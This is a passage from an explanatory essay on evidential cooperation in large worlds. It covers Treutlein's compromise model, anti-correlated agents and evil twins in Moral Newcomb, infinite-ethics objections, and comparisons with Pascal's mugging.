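Treutlein's model gives a rough idea of how much agents with such a tendency would lose. In the model, agents hold one of two sets of values and can divide their resources between the two. Suppose that the benefit is the square root of the resources spent. An agent with 100 units gets √100 = 10 by spending everything on her own goals. If she gives half to the other side's goals, she gets √50 ≈ 7.1 from the half she keeps. If the other side does the same, she gets another 7.1 from their contribution, which raises her total to 14.1, a gain of 41%.

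That is the result when each agent thinks any other agent is equally likely to hold either set of values. The gain falls if agents expect most others to share their values. The following table shows the results from Treutlein's formulas. The last column is for the case where benefits grow with the logarithm of resources and there are a billion units to spend.

| Chance that another agent holds the other values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
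|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.7% |

With square-root returns, cutting the chance from 10% to 1% divides the gain by more than a hundred. You expect fewer agents with the other values to help you, and each of them does less for you because they think agents like you are uncommon. Treutlein credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who called it a "double decrease". With logarithmic returns, the first few units of resources are so valuable that even unlikely partners are worth helping generously, and the gain falls roughly in proportion to the chance.

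Agents with rare values can still benefit from compromise. In another of Treutlein's examples, everyone agrees that three quarters of agents have one set of values and a quarter have the other. Compromise raises the majority's expected benefit from 0.75 to 0.92 and the minority's from 0.25 to 0.39, so the minority gains proportionally more. Compromise works less well when each side expects its own values to be more common than the other side expects them to be. Buhler's argument from common origin implies that the two sides will differ in this way about correlated agents.

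In the same way, it doesn't matter much if most agents ignore superrationality. Treutlein shows that in a large enough population, only the mix of values among the remaining cooperators matters. Suppose the two sets of values are equally common, but 10% of agents who share your values correlate with you and only 0.1% of the others do. Then only about 1% of your correlated agents are potential trading partners. If the other side is in the same position, the gain falls from 41% to about 0.005% with square-root returns, or from 93% to 0.7% with logarithmic ones.

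These results depend on assumptions that may be too favourable. All the agents start with the same view of how values are distributed, and Treutlein warns that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or undermine the analysis altogether. The agents also all settle on the same compromise, the Nash bargaining solution, which in the symmetrical case maximizes the product of what each side gains over having no deal. With more than two sides, some can occasionally do better by leaving that compromise and making a smaller one among themselves. Agents who cannot communicate would then have to guess which groups will form.

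Buhler's main objection is that we cannot work out what our correlated agents value, or in what proportions. Someone who tries to help them might serve the wrong goals and get nothing in return, so he advises continuing as if the argument for cooperation did not exist. He seems to overstate our ignorance, since some favours, such as encouraging others to cooperate, would serve many different values. But the size of the gain depends on how well we choose those favours. If g were 1% instead of 10%, the first example would require about 980 billion agents instead of 98 billion. If we guessed so badly that g fell to zero, compromise would lose no matter how many strangers there were for each copy.

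## Do opposed agents, infinite worlds or tiny probabilities undo the wagers?

All three wagers add up what a great many other agents do, given your choice. So far, the sum has included only agents who tend to choose as you do and don't want the opposite of what you want. A large universe presumably contains others too. An anti-correlated agent tends to do the opposite of what you do, so if you take one box in Newcomb's problem, that is evidence that she takes both. An evil twin does the same as you but wants the opposite, so your values lose something from his decision, whatever they gain from yours.

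### Agents who do the opposite

If your decision to compromise makes a billion strangers 1 percentage point more likely to compromise and another billion 1 point less likely, you should expect no extra cooperators. This is a serious problem for the bet on wide correlation, because the mere possibility of anti-correlated strangers can cancel it. If you give 1% credence to strangers' choices matching yours and 1% to their being the opposite, the two bets cancel, much as a possible god who rewards unbelief would cancel Pascal's bet on one who rewards faith.

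Oesterheld expects anti-correlated agents to be rare. Suppose you believe that 0.1% of the evolved agents who have thought about superrationality cooperate, and then learn that one of them, picked at random, does. You would raise your estimate a little. If that agent were anti-correlated with the rest, you would have to lower it, which seems odd. A few eccentrics may reason as you do and then do the opposite, but evolution is unlikely to produce many of them.

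Oesterheld thinks an agent gains nothing by deliberately anti-correlating her choice with everyone else's so that she defects while they cooperate. If her choice has no link to theirs, she can simply defect, but if it already matches theirs, she should expect them to try the same trick, which leads to more defection. He compares the plan to committing to name the 100th digit of π, whatever it is, and then answering 6 in the hope of making the digit a 6.

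Mathematics also limits how much anti-correlation a group can contain. If Ann always does the opposite of Bea, and Bea always does the opposite of Cat, then Ann and Cat always do the same. The general argument counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and uses covariance to measure how two agents' choices vary together. For two agents who are each equally likely to cooperate or defect, the covariance is 1/4 if they always match and −1/4 if they always differ. An agent's covariance with herself is her variance, which is at most 1/4.

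For n agents, the variance of the total number of cooperators equals the n individual variances plus every agent's covariances with all the others. A variance cannot be negative, so those covariances cannot add up to less than −n/4. For the average agent, the sum of her covariances with the n − 1 others therefore lies between

−1/4 and (n − 1)/4.

With a billion agents, the range is from −0.25 to about 250 million. A thousand agents in two camps of 500 illustrate the lower limit if everyone matches her own camp and does the opposite of the other. If you cooperate, so do the 499 others in your camp, but if you defect, the 500 agents in the other camp cooperate instead. Your cooperation therefore reduces the number of other cooperators by one, whereas it would add 999 if all thousand agents matched.

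Oesterheld tentatively argues from this that if you don't know whether your choice is positively or negatively correlated with the others' on balance, it is prudent to act as if the correlation is positive, because you have so little influence otherwise. This is a further wager, and it assumes that you are a fairly typical agent. If 999 agents always match each other and you alone always do the opposite, the other 999 defect when you cooperate, even though the average covariance is strongly positive. He adds that the details, and perhaps whether the argument works at all, depend on how probable you think each pattern of covariances is.

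MacAskill and colleagues reply to the same worry with the ordinary inductive argument that, unless you have reason to think you are special, you should expect more agents to decide as you do than to do the opposite. They add that an exact balance would be "a rather striking coincidence". If anti-correlated agents outnumbered correlated ones, the stakes would still be higher for EDT, but EDT would recommend taking both boxes in Moral Newcomb.

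### Twins who want the opposite

The limit on covariances does not protect against evil twins, because it concerns what agents do, not what they want. MacAskill and colleagues construct a case in which box A holds $10,000 for an effective charity. Box B holds $20,000 for the charity if a 99% reliable predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the amounts. He gives his money to an anti-charity, where each dollar undoes the good done by one of yours, and his decision always matches yours.

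Under CDT, the twin makes no difference, and taking both boxes is better by $10,000. Under EDT, you first compare what you can expect from your own boxes:

- One box: 0.99 × $20,000 = $19,800
- Both boxes: $10,000 + 0.01 × $20,000 = $10,200

One-boxing is better by $9,600, but it is also evidence that your twin one-boxes, which gives the anti-charity an extra $4,800 in expectation. This reduces the advantage of one-boxing under EDT to $4,800. Even someone who is 60% confident in EDT should therefore take both boxes, because 0.6 × $4,800 = $2,880 is less than 0.4 × $10,000 = $4,000.

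Two such twins would reduce the stakes for EDT to zero. With five, the stakes for EDT would be $14,400, again higher than for CDT, but EDT would then recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. The stakes for EDT are low only when the good and bad effects nearly cancel. MacAskill and colleagues think such a near-cancellation would be another striking coincidence, given the vast number of people who may exist in the future.

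A critic on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, objected that this reply confuses the facts with what you know about them. The critic started from the orthogonality thesis, the view that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Natural selection may favour agents who decide as you do, but the critic saw no reason for it to favour your values over their opposite. The number of good twins, who share your values, almost certainly differs from the number of evil ones. But if you have no idea which are more numerous, your choice gives you no evidence of a net benefit. Suppose there are a million twins, and you think it equally likely that the good ones outnumber the evil ones by 200,000 or the reverse. The expected surplus of good twins is zero, so only your own boxes count.

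The objection is valid, but it works only if your credence that the good twins are in the majority is almost exactly 50%. If it is 51%, you should expect a surplus of 0.51 × 200,000 − 0.49 × 200,000 = 4,000 good twins. That is far more than you need to justify one-boxing in Moral Newcomb, even with only 1% credence in EDT.

In a sequel, the critic considered whether an undecided agent following EDT should find out which kind of twin is more common. Suppose 60% of the twins are good and 40% are evil, and all of them investigate. You and the good twins learn that your values are in the majority, while the evil twins learn that theirs are in the minority. The two groups now have different evidence, so their choices no longer correlate, and each group one-boxes for its own reasons. Even slight evidence could have this effect. But before investigating, you don't know which group you are in, and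 the critic suspected that your hopes and fears would balance, so EDT would again have no higher stakes.

The critic then gave up the even credences after discussing them with Oesterheld. The critic had based them on the idea that many digital minds might have strange values, but had no argument that such minds would be more common than friendly ones. There are reasons to expect the opposite. You know of at least one agent who decides as you do and shares your values, namely yourself. Evolved agents may also disagree about whether to paint a room red or green, but most probably prefer happiness to suffering.

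Evil twins threaten the general argument for following EDT more than they threaten the argument for compromise. One-boxing in Moral Newcomb is evidence that your evil twin has more to spend against you, whereas compromising is evidence that he will stop working against you. Oesterheld describes a similar tug-of-war over a society's values. If you care unusually much about suffering and try to make your society care more about it at the expense of other values, you should expect people elsewhere who care less than average to push their societies the other way. If you all stop, nobody loses much, and everyone can put the effort to better use.

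DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. This would largely remove the worry about evil twins. But it would also weaken the bet on wide correlation, as Buhler's argument from common origin does, because a defender of the wagers who relies on it can expect fewer trading partners.

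### Why infinite totals look equal

If the universe is infinite and every physically possible arrangement of matter occurs infinitely often, then infinitely many exact copies of you face the same choice. This is a problem for a wager that depends on numbers. You should expect infinitely many agents to get ten doses each if you one-box in Moral Newcomb, and one dose each if you take both boxes. In the standard arithmetic of infinite quantities, ten times an infinite number is no larger than the number itself, so the two totals are equal and EDT seems to give you no reason to prefer either option.

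MacAskill and colleagues answer with Catching Up, a principle from the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. Under this principle, one world is better than another if it contains more value within every region of space and time that is centred on you and beyond a certain size. A region with a million copies of you contains ten million saved lives if each copy saves ten and one million if each saves one, and the difference keeps growing with the region.

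To compare acts rather than worlds, they use Frank Arntzenius's version, Expected Catching Up, which replaces the value in each region with the expected value. In a region with N copies of you, including yourself, the stakes in Moral Newcomb are 8.8 × N lives under EDT and 1 life under CDT. With 1% credence in EDT, one-boxing is better in any region with at least 12 copies. With a credence of one in a trillion, you need about 114 billion copies. An infinite universe has that many, so any credence above zero is enough. The exchange rate between the two theories no longer matters either, because counting a life under CDT a million times as heavily only means you need a larger region.

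However, the principle has a serious drawback: it makes the value of a world depend on where people are. Suppose that some agents do as you do and others do the opposite, and that there are infinitely many of each. If the first kind are twice as common in every large region around you, Expected Catching Up favours one-boxing. But because both groups are infinite, the same people could be rearranged so that those saved by the second kind are twice as common in every large region as those saved by the first. Expected Catching Up would then favour taking both boxes, although nobody's life would have become better or worse.

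This conflicts with the Pareto principle, according to which a world is at least as good as another with the same people if everyone in it is at least as well off. Each arrangement is then at least as good as the other, so they are equally good, and moving people around should not change what you ought to do. Pareto is hard to give up, but MacAskill and colleagues cite a result by the philosopher Amanda Askell that anyone who accepts Pareto and some other very plausible assumptions must also accept that a great many infinite worlds cannot be compared. They therefore limit their conclusion to people who want to avoid such widespread incomparability, who will probably hold a view that supports the wager.

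Another such view is Nick Bostrom's hyperreal approach. Hyperreal numbers include infinite numbers that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so ten times an infinite number is ten times as large. These infinite numbers can also be multiplied by probabilities, which makes it possible to compare the stakes under EDT and CDT. Like every theory of infinite value, this approach has difficulties.

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) explains evidential cooperation to newcomers. In the accompanying FAQ, Chi and Aldred argue that infinite ethics is a problem for everyone, not especially for people who cooperate with distant strangers. Oesterheld similarly expects that a solution to infinite ethics will preserve most of what we conclude about finite worlds.

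This reply may be too quick. If your choice affects only ten lives, you can compare outcomes by looking at those ten and ignoring the infinitely many others, which stay the same. But if you compromise in an infinite universe, infinitely many copies of you give up some of their own projects, and infinitely many strangers begin to help you. Whether you gain overall may depend on the order in which you count the copies and strangers. The bet on wide correlation depends on the ratio of strangers to copies, and even that ratio has no definite value until you choose an order.

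This problem affects the wager on a large universe most, because several of the leading models that imply a large universe also imply an infinite one. You could try to bet only on vast, finite universes, but you would need a reason to exclude the infinite ones.

### Small influences and long shots

A wager that works at a credence of one in a trillion may remind you of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to do an astronomical amount of good in return. You are almost certain that he is lying, but however low your credence, he can promise so much that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. If you think it would be foolish to pay, you may also reject a similar argument for rearranging your life to benefit distant civilizations.

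Oesterheld replies that a small influence on each of many agents is different from a small chance of a huge reward. Suppose a box holds a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. Any particular ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains quite a few blue ones. The expected number is 1,000, give or take about 30. The same reasoning applies to his billion weakly correlated agents, provided they decide mostly independently of one another.

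Suppose instead that someone fills the box in a single step, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making every ball blue and a 999 in 1,000 chance of making none blue. The expected number is still 1,000, but there will almost certainly be no blue balls. Your credence in a theory works like this second box. EDT is either correct for all agents or for none, so adding agents raises the stakes without making the theory more likely to be right. The same is true of the size of the universe.

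The bet on wide correlation involves both kinds of probability. A weak correlation with each of many strangers is like the first box, while a low credence that there is any such correlation is like the second. The inequality for that wager multiplies the two, which works for calculating an expected value but doesn't distinguish between them, and that distinction matters here. The strangers may also be less independent than the balls. As a commenter on the FAQ pointed out, agents who reason alike may share biases, so their attempts to do good could all fail for the same reason.

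In the FAQ, Chi and Aldred accept the objection for someone who is nearly certain of CDT and cooperates only because the stakes would be so high if she were wrong. They too are uncomfortable with betting on philosophical views that one finds absurd, but they deny that anyone is justified in being so confident of CDT. This makes the bet on acausal decision theory the most vulnerable of the three to the objection. The bet is no more like a mugging than fire insurance is for a reader with 10% or 20% credence in EDT, but it is hard to see how it differs from one if that credence is one in a billion.

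A reader who doubts more than one assumption also has to multiply the credences. If the assumptions are treated as independent, giving 50% to a large universe, 20% to an acausal theory and 10% to wide correlation means giving 1% to the combination. That is low, but people routinely take precautions against risks of 1%. If each credence were 1%, their product would be one in a million, and the comparison with the mugging would be more convincing.

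### Betting that you have no acausal effects

There is also a wager in the opposite direction. If acausal influence is real and the universe is large, your choices may be linked to events among strange beings you know nothing about, with effects that could be enormously good or bad. You would then be clueless about which of your options was better. If you have no acausal influence, you can at least judge some of your options by their ordinary effects. So you might as well act as if you have none, since that is the only case in which you know what to do.

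In the FAQ, Chi and Aldred reply that anyone who always assumes she is not clueless will have to make many other uncomfortable bets. For example, ordinary acts have causal effects over thousands of years that nobody can foresee, and she would have to act as if those effects did not exist. They also point out that if acausal influence is real, you have it whether or not you try to cooperate, so even someone who works only on improving the lives of farm animals would be linked to the same strange beings.

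The reverse wager does not follow from expected value either, as another calculation from the comments on the FAQ shows. Suppose you give 10% credence to acausal influence. If it is real, you can say only that the expected value of some act lies between −5 × 10^50 and 10^51. If it is not, the expected value is 10^20. The overall expected value then lies between about −5 × 10^49 and 10^50, and the 10^20 is too small to matter. You are still clueless about whether the act is good in expectation, even though you think there is a 90% chance that it is simply good.

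The reverse wager resembles Oesterheld's reason for not betting on modal realism, but the stakes may differ. If modal realism makes every act equally good, nothing is at stake under it, so it doesn't affect which act is best. If acausal influence leaves you clueless, the stakes may be enormous even though you don't know which option is better. To leave them out, you need a separate principle that lets you ignore effects you cannot assess. Such a principle may be defensible, but it would also exclude many of the long-term effects that altruists usually care about.
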